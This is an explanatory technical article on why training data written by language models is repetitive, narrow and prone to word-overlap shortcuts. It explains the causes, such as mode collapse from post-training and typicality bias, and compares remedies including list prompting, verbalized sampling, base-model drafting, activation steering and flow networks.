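# Repetition, low diversity and word-overlap shortcuts in training data written by language models

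## How language models are prompted to write training examples

Synthetic training data is text that a program produces to train a machine-learning model. Early on, developers made it by swapping synonyms into existing sentences, or by translating a sentence into another language and back to get a paraphrase. Large language models greatly expanded the practice, because a developer can now describe the wanted text in ordinary words and get as many examples as the budget allows. The *generator* is the language model that receives the prompt and writes the examples. The *trained model* learns from those examples and is often much smaller, such as a classifier that sorts customer reviews into positive and negative, or the component of a search engine that matches queries with documents.

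Researchers have documented three faults in training data written by language models. The data often repeats the same content, and its examples cover few topics and forms. Also, when an example pairs two texts, such as a search query and a document that answers it, the two often share so many words that a model trained on them can match words and ignore meaning.

### Why developers generate data

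Cost is the most obvious reason to use language models to write training examples. In *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models*, Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu (2025) report that human labels for 3,000 sentences from movie reviews cost between $221 and $300 and took about 1,000 minutes. GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, produced 3,000 labelled sentences in about 46 minutes for $14.37. However, a classifier trained on 6,000 generated sentences reached only 76% accuracy, compared with 88% after training on 3,000 human-labelled ones. GPT-3 is far behind current models, so the size of this accuracy gap is mostly of historical interest.

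More recently, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues got better results with generated examples in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026). They had Meta's Llama-3 70B write examples for classification tasks in 11 languages and trained smaller models on them. With as few as 50 generated examples, the smaller models were on average more accurate than Llama-3 70B itself, except on sentiment with the least resource-intensive kind of training. But adding more generated examples soon stopped helping, while adding more human-labelled ones continued to help. The researchers attributed this to the generated text being less diverse and informative.

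Sometimes the real text exists but developers cannot use it. Student feedback on courses is private and expensive to label, so *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) offers 10,000 generated course reviews instead. Generating text also gives developers more control over the examples. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Qwen3 Embedding* that a prompt can set the task, language, length and difficulty of an example, while a developer who collects pairs from web forums cannot choose these properties.

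Language models now write training data in large quantities. Zhang and colleagues generated about 150 million text pairs for Alibaba's search models, and *Bekko Embedding* (2026) describes about 160 million. *It's All Training* (2026) trains entire language models on almost 80 billion tokens (word pieces) of text generated mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles.

### Writing from an instruction alone

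In the simplest procedure the developer picks a label, writes an instruction that describes a text with that label, and sends the same instruction to the generator again and again. Suppose the instruction is "Write a short positive review of a pair of headphones." The generator might return this (the example is invented):

> I absolutely love these headphones! The sound quality is amazing and they are comfortable enough to wear all day.

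The developer stores the text with the label *positive* and repeats the call. The developer chooses the label before the model writes the text, whereas in ordinary annotation somebody finds a review first and then decides whether it is positive.

*ZeroGen* (2022) used an unfinished sentence that introduced a positive movie review as a prompt, and it lists "Good film!!!" as one of the completions. Later work has kept the same workflow with better models. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026), Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues generated 50 texts per label for sentiment and 20 per label for news-style topics, trained a small classifier on them, and tested it on human-written text.

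Many developers add a few real examples to the instruction, which is called few-shot prompting. Prompting without examples is called zero-shot. Pecher and colleagues put ten human-written examples into their prompts. According to Nadăs and colleagues, such examples keep the output on task, but the generator tends to repeat their patterns. With either method, if the prompt stays the same from call to call, all variation comes from the randomness with which the generator picks its words, and this produces less variety than one might expect.

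### Writing from a seed

A seed is material that the developer puts into the prompt to vary the output: a topic, an attribute, a persona, a document. For search data the usual seed is a document. Take an invented passage from a gardening site:

> Overwatering is the most common cause of yellow leaves in potted basil. It helps to let the top two centimetres of soil dry out before watering again.

The developer adds the instruction "Write a search query that this passage answers," and the generator returns:

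> What is the most common cause of yellow leaves in potted basil?

The passage is the *source document*. The developer records it as relevant to the query without anyone having to judge its relevance, because the generator wrote the query from that passage.

In *Study on LLMs for Promptagator-Style Dense Retriever Training*, Gwon, Jedidi and Lin (2025) ran this procedure with ten open models on seven document collections. They sampled up to 100,000 documents per collection and generated eight queries for each, for a total of up to 800,000 queries per run. The instruction varied by collection. For scientific abstracts, the model had to write a claim for which the abstract contained all the necessary evidence. Generating the queries for one collection would have cost about $124 at OpenAI's prices at the time. An open model with 3 billion parameters, which a developer can run in-house, did about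 as well as models several times its size.

Developers can combine several seeds. Zhang and colleagues matched each document with five candidate personas from a library and had the generator choose the one most likely to read the document, then specified the query's type, length, difficulty and language in the same prompt.

The two procedures overlap. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models*, used no source documents. They first prompted GPT-4 to brainstorm lists of about 20 search tasks, such as finding a company's financial reports from its stock ticker. They then put one of those tasks in a new prompt, with instructions to invent a query, a relevant document and a misleading document. The task, itself model-generated, served as the seed. This produced 500,000 examples in 93 languages from 150,000 distinct task instructions. They had also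 tried generating the task and the texts with a single prompt, but found the results less diverse.

### What a retriever learns from a pair

A *retriever* turns every query and every document into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, and ranks documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. The common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

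$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training is meant to place the basil passage near a query such as "why is my herb plant going pale", although the two share almost no words.

The retriever needs both relevant and irrelevant documents for training. A *positive* is a document labelled as relevant to the query. A *hard negative* looks relevant but is not. For the basil query, it could be a passage that begins "Yellow leaves in potted lemon trees usually point to a lack of iron." A passage about bicycle tyres would be an easy negative.

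The standard training objective is a contrastive loss called InfoNCE, which goes back to *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). For a query $q$, its positive $d^+$ and negatives $d_i^-$, it is

$$L=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(q,d^+)/\tau)}{\exp(\cos(q,d^+)/\tau)+\sum_i\exp(\cos(q,d_i^-)/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the retriever would pick the positive from all the candidate passages, and training adjusts the retriever to raise it. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity affect this probability. Wang and colleagues used 0.02, which makes small differences matter a great deal. Suppose the basil passage has similarity 0.80 to the query, the lemon-tree passage 0.78 and the bicycle passage 0.10. The probability of picking the basil passage is then about 0.73 and the loss about 0.31. If training lowers the lemon-tree passage's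 similarity to 0.70, the probability rises above 0.99 and the loss falls almost to zero. The bicycle passage has no noticeable effect in either case, so a retriever trained only on easy negatives soon has nothing left to learn from them.

The survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) reports results on MS MARCO, a large Microsoft collection of web-search queries and passages. It uses mean reciprocal rank, which averages one over the rank of the first relevant passage. Retrievers scored 0.261 when trained with in-batch negatives, which are the positives of the other queries in the same training batch, and 0.299 once developers added hard negatives. However, some hard negatives may be relevant passages that nobody labeled, since one study in the survey estimated that 70% of the top-ranked passages without a label were relevant. In-batch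 negatives run a similar risk when the data is repetitive. If two queries in a batch are near-duplicates, the positive of one probably answers the other as well, and the loss pushes apart a query and a document that should be matched.

Retrievers have an old rival that learns nothing. BM25 is a formula from the late twentieth century that scores a document by the query words it contains:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\text{IDF}(w)\,\frac{f(w,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|d|/\text{avgdl}\right)}$$

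Here $f(w,d)$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the document, $|d|$ is the document's length, avgdl is the average length in the collection, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. IDF is a weight that is larger for rarer words. Word order doesn't affect the score, and a word that is absent from the document adds zero. For the query "why is my herb plant going pale", the basil passage matches only on "is", which adds almost nothing because the word is so common. BM25 is therefore a useful baseline for measuring how well word matching alone performs.

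Quite far, as it happens. Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021), in *BEIR*, assembled a benchmark of 18 search collections from fields as different as finance and biomedicine, and found that retrievers with training data from elsewhere often did worse than BM25. Their score is nDCG@10, which looks at the first ten results and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. In the version for yes-or-no relevance that *LaPraDoR* (2022) sets out, with $r_i=1$ if the document at rank $i$ is relevant and 0 otherwise,

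$$\text{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \text{nDCG@10}=\frac{\text{DCG@10}}{\text{IDCG@10}}$$

where IDCG@10 is the DCG@10 of the best possible ranking. With a single relevant document, first place scores 1, third place 0.5 and eleventh place 0. Papers often multiply by 100. On that scale BM25 averaged 39.1 on the seven collections of Gwon and colleagues. Contriever, a retriever with no labelled training, averaged 35.9, and after training on generated queries it averaged between 43.7 and 46.2 with nine of the ten generators. (The smallest generator managed 39.6.)

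Generated queries can train a retriever about as well as real ones. In *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained the same retriever twice on 10,000 MS MARCO documents, once with queries that people had typed into Bing and once with generated queries, labelling the documents in the same way both times. The average BEIR score was 42.18 with the human queries and 42.87 with the generated ones. The difference is small, but it means that the faults described below are not reasons to reject generated data altogether.

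### The three faults in the invented examples

| Fault | What the generator returns | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The headphone review above and, forty calls later, "I absolutely love these headphones! The sound is amazing and they're so comfortable I wear them all day." | The second review adds almost nothing to the first |
| Low diversity | A thousand positive reviews, nearly all about sound, comfort or battery life | No review praises a quick refund, or a pair that survived the washing machine |
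| Lexical overlap | "What is the most common cause of yellow leaves in potted basil?" | Eleven of the twelve words stand in the passage |

Both headphone reviews are plausible and have the right label, and the same might be true of all thousand texts. Checking examples one at a time cannot reveal repetition or narrowness, which are properties of the whole set. Wang and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, which would leave both reviews in place. Changing the wording of the instruction does not necessarily help either. *It's All Training* reports that one large model, prompted with a rotating set of instructions, still settled into a narrow range of phrasings and formats.

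Gwon and colleagues may have found a case where good examples made a poor training set. They had a large model grade generated queries for relevance on two collections. With default sampling settings, retrievers trained on the sets with higher grades tended to perform worse (a rank correlation of −0.48 over 21 sets). One of their two explanations, which they did not test, is that the eight queries for each document were individually good but very similar to one another.

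Overlap, by contrast, is visible in a single pair, but it can be mistaken for quality. The basil query is clear, and the passage answers it exactly. Overlap does harm when most pairs in the set have it, because a model can then find the right answer by matching shared words. Real data contains starker cases. *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025), an open reproduction of Wang and colleagues' data, prints a sample in which a 20-word query about air pollution and heart disease appears word for word in the last part of its positive document. Some developers try to prevent this. The prompt in *Negative Matters* (2025), for example, includes the line "Avoid copying the query verbatim."

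Lyu and colleagues had a related problem with financial questions. Their first-round queries summarised the source documents instead of resembling questions from a person with a money problem, and the resulting retriever scored below one trained on MS MARCO. After the system revised its instructions, nDCG@10 rose by 23.1% and the retriever outscored the one trained on MS MARCO. But the revision also changed how the system labelled documents, so the better queries may explain only part of the improvement.

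Repetition, low diversity and copied words can all be present in one data set from one generator, and they can harm the first model that trains on it. They are distinct from "model collapse", the degradation over successive generations of models that train on the output of earlier ones. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) counted eight different definitions of model collapse in the literature.

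## Why repeated calls to a model return similar examples

Repeated calls to a model return similar examples because, after post-training, the model's probabilities often don't match the variety the developer wants. This is usually called mode collapse, a tendency to return one or a few outputs where many would be acceptable. The calls are independent, since the model keeps no memory from one to the next, but they all sample from the same probabilities. Suppose one real headphone review in a hundred praises a quick refund. Ten thousand calls with the same instruction will produce about a hundred such reviews only if the model generates them at about the same rate.

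### Asking for a random number

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested repeated sampling on tasks where the correct distribution is known. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times for a uniformly random integer from 1 to 100. It returned 42 in 78% of calls, and only 15 of the 100 numbers appeared. Asked for an integer from 1 to 10, it returned 7 in 97% of calls. When the researchers explicitly ruled out 42, the model never returned it, but it returned 37 in 52% of calls.

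One way to express the damage is the collision probability, which Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use to compare models with people. It is the chance that two independent calls return the same thing:

$$c=\sum_i p_i^2$$

For a hundred equally likely numbers, $c$ is 1%. GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls, so its $c$ is at least 0.78², or about 60%. The inverse, $1/c$, is the number of equally likely options that would repeat as often. For GPT-4o it is less than two, even though the model had a hundred numbers to choose from.

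Stating the desired distribution in the prompt did not make the model follow it. Jang and colleagues asked for A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and got A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the probabilities, they got B in all 200. They score such results by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the desired and observed shares. It ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap, and is 0.3 in both cases here.

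The same random-number prompt gave these results with other models:

| Model | Favourite number | Share of 200 calls | Different numbers returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |

GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, does far better than the rest but still produces fewer than the roughly 87 different numbers expected from 200 truly random draws. It also missed three of five stated distributions by more than 0.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, is the most extreme case in the table, so the problem has not faded steadily with each new release.

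The LessWrong post *training language models for controlled stochasticity 2* has examples somewhat closer to product reviews than random integers are. It reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday, and that four cities make up 75% of the answers when Google's Gemma-3 names cities. Models that write multiple-choice questions also tend to put the correct answer at option C, so a model trained on those questions could learn to choose C.

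A longer text involves hundreds of word choices, each with some randomness, so two calls rarely return the same review word for word. The content still repeats, though how much varies a lot. When Jang and colleagues asked open-ended survey questions, Qwen3-8B's answers about its city of residence varied, but less than a choice between two equally likely cities would. Llama 3.1 8B's answers varied about as much as a choice among 28 equally likely cities.

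### Why a higher temperature does not repair it

The obvious remedy is to turn up the randomness. Before choosing a token, the model gives every candidate a score $z_i$, called a logit, and the sampling procedure turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the sampling temperature, a setting that the developer controls (it has nothing to do with the $\tau$ in a retriever's loss). A higher $T$ flattens the distribution. For any two options, the result depends only on the gap between their scores:

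$$\frac{p_A}{p_B}=\exp\left(\frac{z_A-z_B}{T}\right)$$

In the 70/30 task, Jang and colleagues measured a gap of more than 14 nats, the natural-logarithm unit in which logits come. At $T=1$, a gap of 14 makes A about 1.2 million times as likely as B. To get a ratio of 7 to 3, the developer needs

$$T=\frac{14}{\ln(7/3)}\approx\frac{14}{0.85}\approx 17$$

OpenAI's interface allows a maximum temperature of 2, at which B would appear about once in 1,100 calls. A temperature of 17 would ruin the text even if it were allowed, because temperature applies to every token in the vocabulary. At $T=17$, a nonsensical token whose log-probability is 40 nats below the best token's would have about a tenth of the best token's weight, and a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of such tokens.

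Asking for a 70/30 split more than doubled the gap, which was 6.5 nats without the request. The model seems to treat the stated probabilities as a hint about which answer is right.

The gap was smaller for a three-way split of 50/30/20, at 3.75 nats, but by the same arithmetic it would still need a temperature of about 7. In a more realistic test, the researchers had GPT-4o answer opinion-poll questions as different respondents and compared the pooled answers with real polls. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 reduced the distance between the two only from 0.479 to 0.463.

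### Which stage of training narrows the output

A base model has only learned to continue text from the web and other sources. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The model then goes through preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, often followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The developers of OLMo-2, an open model family, released a copy of the model after each stage, so Jang and colleagues could measure how far each copy was from the target distribution. The average distance over five targets rose with each stage, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning.

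More training alone does not have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder is the Qwen2.5 base model trained on trillions more tokens of non-instruction data, and its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203. The instruction-tuned version of the same base model scored 0.540. In another test, the researchers added a fraction of the difference in weights between a base model and its tuned version to the base model. The distance rose as they added more of the difference, and it kept rising when they added 125% of it.

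Post-training amplifies a weakness that is already present in the base model. The base models in these tests, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, were not good samplers themselves. All three that the researchers compared with a tuned version failed on both of the harder five-option targets.

Preference training, which many researchers have blamed, may not be the only cause. The distance also grew from 0.20 to 0.45 between the base and tuned versions of Mistral 7B v0.3, and public descriptions of that model mention only supervised fine-tuning.

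Is supervised fine-tuning then bound to narrow a model's output? Skobelev and colleagues argue that it is not. They divide the model's collision probability by that of the people it should imitate and call the result $R$, so that $R=2$ means the model has half as many effective options as people do. If $p$ is the human distribution and $b$ is the average error of the fine-tuned model's distribution, the expected value is

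$$\mathbb{E}[R]=1+\frac{\text{variance}+\lVert b\rVert^2+2\,p\cdot b}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Here, variance means variation between repeated training runs. Neither it nor the squared error can be negative, so both contribute to collapse. The last term in the numerator can have either sign. It is negative when the model gives too little probability to the answers people favour, and it can then outweigh the other two terms, making the model's answers more varied than people's.

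Both cases occur in practice. On survey questions, three of the four tuned models in the study started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, all four started between 0.74 and 1.64. Additional fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. So the narrowing in OLMo-2 and Mistral probably comes more from the example answers their developers used than from supervised fine-tuning itself. It also means that a developer with plenty of real text can repair a generator by training it on that text, although such a developer has less need for one.

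### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, locate one cause of mode collapse in the people who rate answers for preference training. Psychologists have found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, a reward model that learns from their ratings will reward ordinary wording as well as quality. For a given prompt, the reward for an answer $y$ then has three parts:

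$$r(y)=u(y)+\alpha\log\pi_0(y)+\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the real quality of the answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability that the base model gives it (a stand-in for how typical it is), $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. To check that $\alpha$ is above zero, the researchers used HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities.

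Preference training looks for the model $\pi$ that earns the most reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The solution is a standard result, $\pi^*\propto\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$. Inserting the biased reward turns the term with $\alpha$ into an extra power of $\pi_0$. The noise term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels. With $\gamma$ as shorthand for $1+\alpha/\beta$, this leaves

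$$\pi^*(y)\propto e^{u(y)/\beta}\,\pi_0(y)^{\gamma}$$

Now take a prompt with many equally good answers, such as the request for a headphone review. The exponential factor is the same for all of them, and only $\pi_0^{\gamma}$ decides. Suppose the base model opens the review in one of three ways, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\gamma=3$ these become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. With $\gamma=7$ the favourite has 0.97. A small $\beta$ makes $\gamma$ large, so even a mild preference for the familiar can have a drastic effect. (The estimates of $\alpha$ don't reveal $\gamma$ for any actual model, since that depends on $\beta$ and on the scale of the rewards.)

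Raising the sampling temperature does not cancel the sharpening, even though the formula has the form of a lower temperature. The sharpening applies to whole answers, while the sampling temperature acts on one token at a time.

Typicality bias in ratings can explain only part of the observed collapse. The derivation needs ratings, and Mistral 7B apparently had none. In OLMo-2, the distance rose by 0.206 in total. Of this, 0.085 came with supervised fine-tuning, before any preference data, 0.090 with preference training, and 0.031 with the final reinforcement learning. On these figures, typicality bias can directly explain less than half of the rise. It might also have an indirect effect, for instance if a preference-tuned model wrote the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, but the derivation doesn't cover that case. Zhang and colleagues offer typicality bias as an addition to other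 causes, which include overfitting during supervised fine-tuning. Their relative importance also varies by model. According to earlier research that Skobelev and colleagues review, some model families lose most of their diversity in supervised fine-tuning and others in preference training.

### Different models, similar answers

Pooling the output of several models may not add much variety, because different models can favour the same answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave 25 models the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" 50 times each and reported that the answers fell into two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. On a larger set of open-ended prompts, the paper turned answers into vectors and found that pairs of answers to the same prompt often had a cosine similarity above 0.8, compared with a median of about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts.

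*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects to the comparison with unrelated prompts, because two metaphors about time share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary even when they express different ideas. Among pairs of answers that did express different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

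They also repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, some of which offered several metaphors. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. One metaphor dominated, and many others were rare. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, but pooling answers from the 15 models would still not have removed this repetition.

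Neither paper collected human answers to the same prompts. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared model stories with human ones. They took 44 prompts, and stories people had posted for them, from a Reddit forum where amateurs write short stories. Ten models wrote stories for the same prompts, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, all from 2026. A judge read a reference story and two candidates and decided which candidate's narrative was closer to the reference. When the reference came from one model and the candidates from another model and a person, human judges chose the model's story 91% of the time.

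The researchers also ran the comparison on a much larger scale with an automatic method that agreed with the human judges in 82% of cases. When the method compared a person's story with one by another person and one by a model, it rated the other person's story as more similar only 30.8% of the time. The researchers interpret this to mean that large models write something close to an average story.

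Among their three copies of OLMo 3 7B, the one with supervised fine-tuning alone wrote the stories least similar to one another and was the only one appreciably affected by temperature. This fits the typicality account better than the random-number results do.

Models do differ in word choice. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, had 16 open models write 1.1 million poems from about 70,000 different prompts. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. But Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of theirs, while no other model used it in more than 2%. GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66%. Pooling generators from several families would therefore make each one's favorite words less frequent in the data, but judging by the stories, it would add less variety to the underlying ideas.

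### Asking for many examples in one call

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably raised measured diversity, whereas *Artificial Hivemind* had concluded that the solution must lie in training. The size of the increase depends on the change. In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to generate data from three real examples. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the generated examples, so lower numbers mean more variety.

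| Procedure | Emails | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one example per call | 0.574 | 0.427 |
| GPT-4o, each new example to differ from earlier ones | 0.511 | 0.398 |
| GPT-4o, many examples in one call | 0.363 | 0.347 |
| Llama 3.1 70B base model, one example per call | 0.350 | 0.313 |

Asking for a list requires nothing extra and brings GPT-4o most of the way to the base model's diversity. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for random digits from 1 to 5 in lists of different lengths. The distance from the uniform distribution was 0.60 with one item per list, 0.24 with two and zero with five. Matching a skewed distribution over five options took about ten items. With lists of 20, GPT-5.4 and the four other models in the comparison also came within 0.05 of every target distribution. Lists probably help because the model's earlier answers are part of its input. When a model has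 to give a single digit, it gives the one it most often produces, but after "3, 1, 5" it is more likely to continue with a digit that has not appeared yet.

The model composes a well-balanced list, but repeats it when the developer asks for another. Jang and colleagues requested the list of 20 ten times, and the items came back in nearly the same order each time (a rank correlation of at least 0.96). Lists of reviews would presumably vary more than lists of digits, but a developer who wants 10,000 reviews in batches of 20 should expect the batches to resemble one another. Requesting much longer lists doesn't solve the problem, because quality drops when a single call has to produce too many examples, as Zhang and colleagues noticed.

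*Verbalized sampling* prompts a model for several responses, such as five, and the probability of each. The prompt can also ask for responses from the tails of the distribution, with probabilities below 0.10. According to Zhang and colleagues, a prompt for one joke produces the most typical joke, and a prompt for five jokes produces a uniform list of related ones. A prompt for jokes with probabilities should produce something like the distribution that the base model learned. In one test, they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, and the averaged answers closely matched how often each state appears in a large web corpus. Direct prompts kept returning California and Texas.

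In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct prompts and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. The paper also reports that maths problems generated this way made better training data.

It is less clear whether the probabilities themselves contribute much. In creative writing the method beat plain lists, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two on questions with many possible answers and found little difference. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, a plain list covered 92.8% of the possibilities and a list with probabilities covered 87.2%. For Llama 8B the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. The papers may differ because of their tasks, since a model can list all the US states but not all possible poems. Training data that matches the distribution of the web also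 has few examples of whatever is rare on the web, and those may be the examples the developer needs most.

Stated probabilities are useful when there are few enough options to list. Jang and colleagues asked the model for the distribution in a machine-readable format, then sampled from it with an ordinary random-number generator. The result was within 0.05 of every target. A developer can use the same method to choose a review's length or star rating before the model writes it, and could extend it to drawing topics or personas from a list.

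Rewording the prompt is another easy way to get more varied answers. For five open-ended survey questions, Jang and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases each and picked one at random for every call. With four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, this multiplied the effective number of answers by about 2.7 on average. Changes to spacing and punctuation had no such effect. But if each paraphrase mainly changes which answer is most common, ten paraphrases add only about ten common answers, and a run of 10,000 calls will soon repeat them.

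### Showing the generator its earlier output

The model may repeat itself because it can't see what it wrote in other calls. To address this, the developer can put the earlier examples into the prompt and ask for something different. In the *BARE* comparison, this helped a little, but much less than a list did.

Thennal D K and Hatzel had several models take turns writing stories. Each model saw all the stories its group had written so far for the same prompt and was told to write one as different as possible. Each model's stories became less similar to one another, but they were still far closer to other models' stories than to human ones. The models apparently avoided particular stories but stayed within the range of stories that all of them tend to write. GPT-5.2 did worst, because the judge kept finding its stories similar to the reference story, regardless of who had written the reference.

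The procedure also becomes expensive if every call includes all earlier examples. Generating 1,000 examples of 100 tokens each then requires about 50 million input tokens, and generating 10,000 requires about 5 billion. A developer could include only a sample of the earlier examples, but then the model can repeat the ones left out. The calls also have to run one after another, whereas independent calls can run in parallel.

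### Drafting with a base model

Post-training causes much of the loss of diversity, so Zhu and colleagues used a base model to write the first drafts. In their method, BARE (short for Base-Refine), the base model reads three real examples and continues with a new one, starting afresh each time. An instruction-tuned model then corrects each draft, prompted to fix errors and ambiguities but leave the theme unchanged.

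A maths problem in the paper shows why the drafts need correction. In the problem, 45 pupils go on a trip and each bus holds 23. The base model's solution was to rent one bus and put the other 22 pupils in the school's van, which the problem had never mentioned. The tuned model's version stated that there was no van and changed the answer to two buses.

The researchers generated 1,000 school maths problems with each method, trained Llama 3.2 1B on each set and tested it on 500 problems from GSM8K, a standard benchmark. Training on GPT-4o's problems gave an accuracy of 22.4%. When a Llama 3.1 70B base model wrote the drafts and GPT-4o refined them, accuracy rose to 35.8%, higher than the 26.6% from the benchmark's own human-written training problems. A fairer test leaves out GPT-4o. Problems from the tuned Llama 3.1 70B alone gave 17.8%, while problems drafted by the base version and refined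 by the tuned one gave 29.8%. The 12-point gain must come from the drafts, because the same tuned model handled both sets.

Base models are not always more varied. On a set of programming questions, the Llama base model copied phrases from its three examples, and its outputs had a higher average similarity (0.468) than the tuned model's (0.389). The method also needs a base model, and companies that sell access to their strongest models generally offer only the tuned versions, so the drafts have to come from an open model. That model can be much weaker than the one that refines its drafts, as in the combination with GPT-4o.

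### Steering the model's activations

Activation steering changes a model's internal activations during generation without changing the prompt or the weights. Activations are the numbers that each layer produces for every token. Cegin and colleagues averaged the activations for human-written sentences and for machine back-translations of the same sentences, then subtracted the machine average from the human one. The resulting vector points from machine-like text towards human text. As the model generates text, the developer multiplies this vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations of one layer.

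The researchers used steered generators to write training examples for small classifiers in 11 languages. When they used a plain prompt and steered about a fifth of the way through the layers, the classifiers' F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100) rose by 2.3 to 4.6 points on average, depending on the generator. The generated text also became more varied in most configurations, although the method wasn't designed to increase variety.

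These averages somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers used human-labelled validation data to choose the best strength for every language and task. Early steering helped in 98% of cases with this tuning, but in only 80% with one fixed strength per generator and layer. The right strength also differs greatly between models. The researchers used values from 25 to 100 for Gemma 2 and from 1 to 4 for Llama 3.1, which often repeated itself or returned nothing at the upper end of its range. When the prompt included examples, the effect on diversity was inconsistent. Variety of meaning rose by 23% for Gemma 2 9B with early steering and fell by 45% for Llama 3.1 8B with steering at a middle layer. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, and both model families in the test date from 2024.

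### Sampling in proportion to a reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to maximize reward, so once the model has found the output with the highest reward, producing anything else would not increase its reward. A generative flow network instead learns to produce each output $x$ with probability proportional to its reward $R(x)$. If there are three possible outputs, with rewards of 5, 3 and 2, the network should produce them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

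Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, applied this to conversations between maths tutors and students. A small network first plans the conversation as a sequence of moves, such as a hint from the tutor or a sign of confusion from the student. A language model, either GPT-5.6-terra or Gemini 2.5 Flash, then writes a sentence for each move. The reward is high for plans that resemble real conversations in length, in the mix of moves and in the order of moves. Training minimises

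$$L=\Big(\log Z+\sum_t\log P(a_t\mid s_{t-1})-\log R(x)\Big)^2$$

where $P(a_t\mid s_{t-1})$ is the probability of the next move given the conversation so far and $Z$ is a number that the network learns along the way. The sum is the log-probability of the whole plan. The loss is therefore zero when the plan's probability equals $R(x)/Z$, which is the proportionality that the researchers want.

The generated conversations were scored from 0 to 1 on how much of the range of real conversations they covered. A fresh set of real conversations scores 0.96. With GPT-5.6-terra as the writer, the flow network reached 0.57. A planner with the same architecture and reward, but trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, reached 0.17. GPT-5.6-terra on its own, with example conversations and a scenario in the prompt, reached 0.09, so a recent and capable model still covered very little of what tutors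 and students do.

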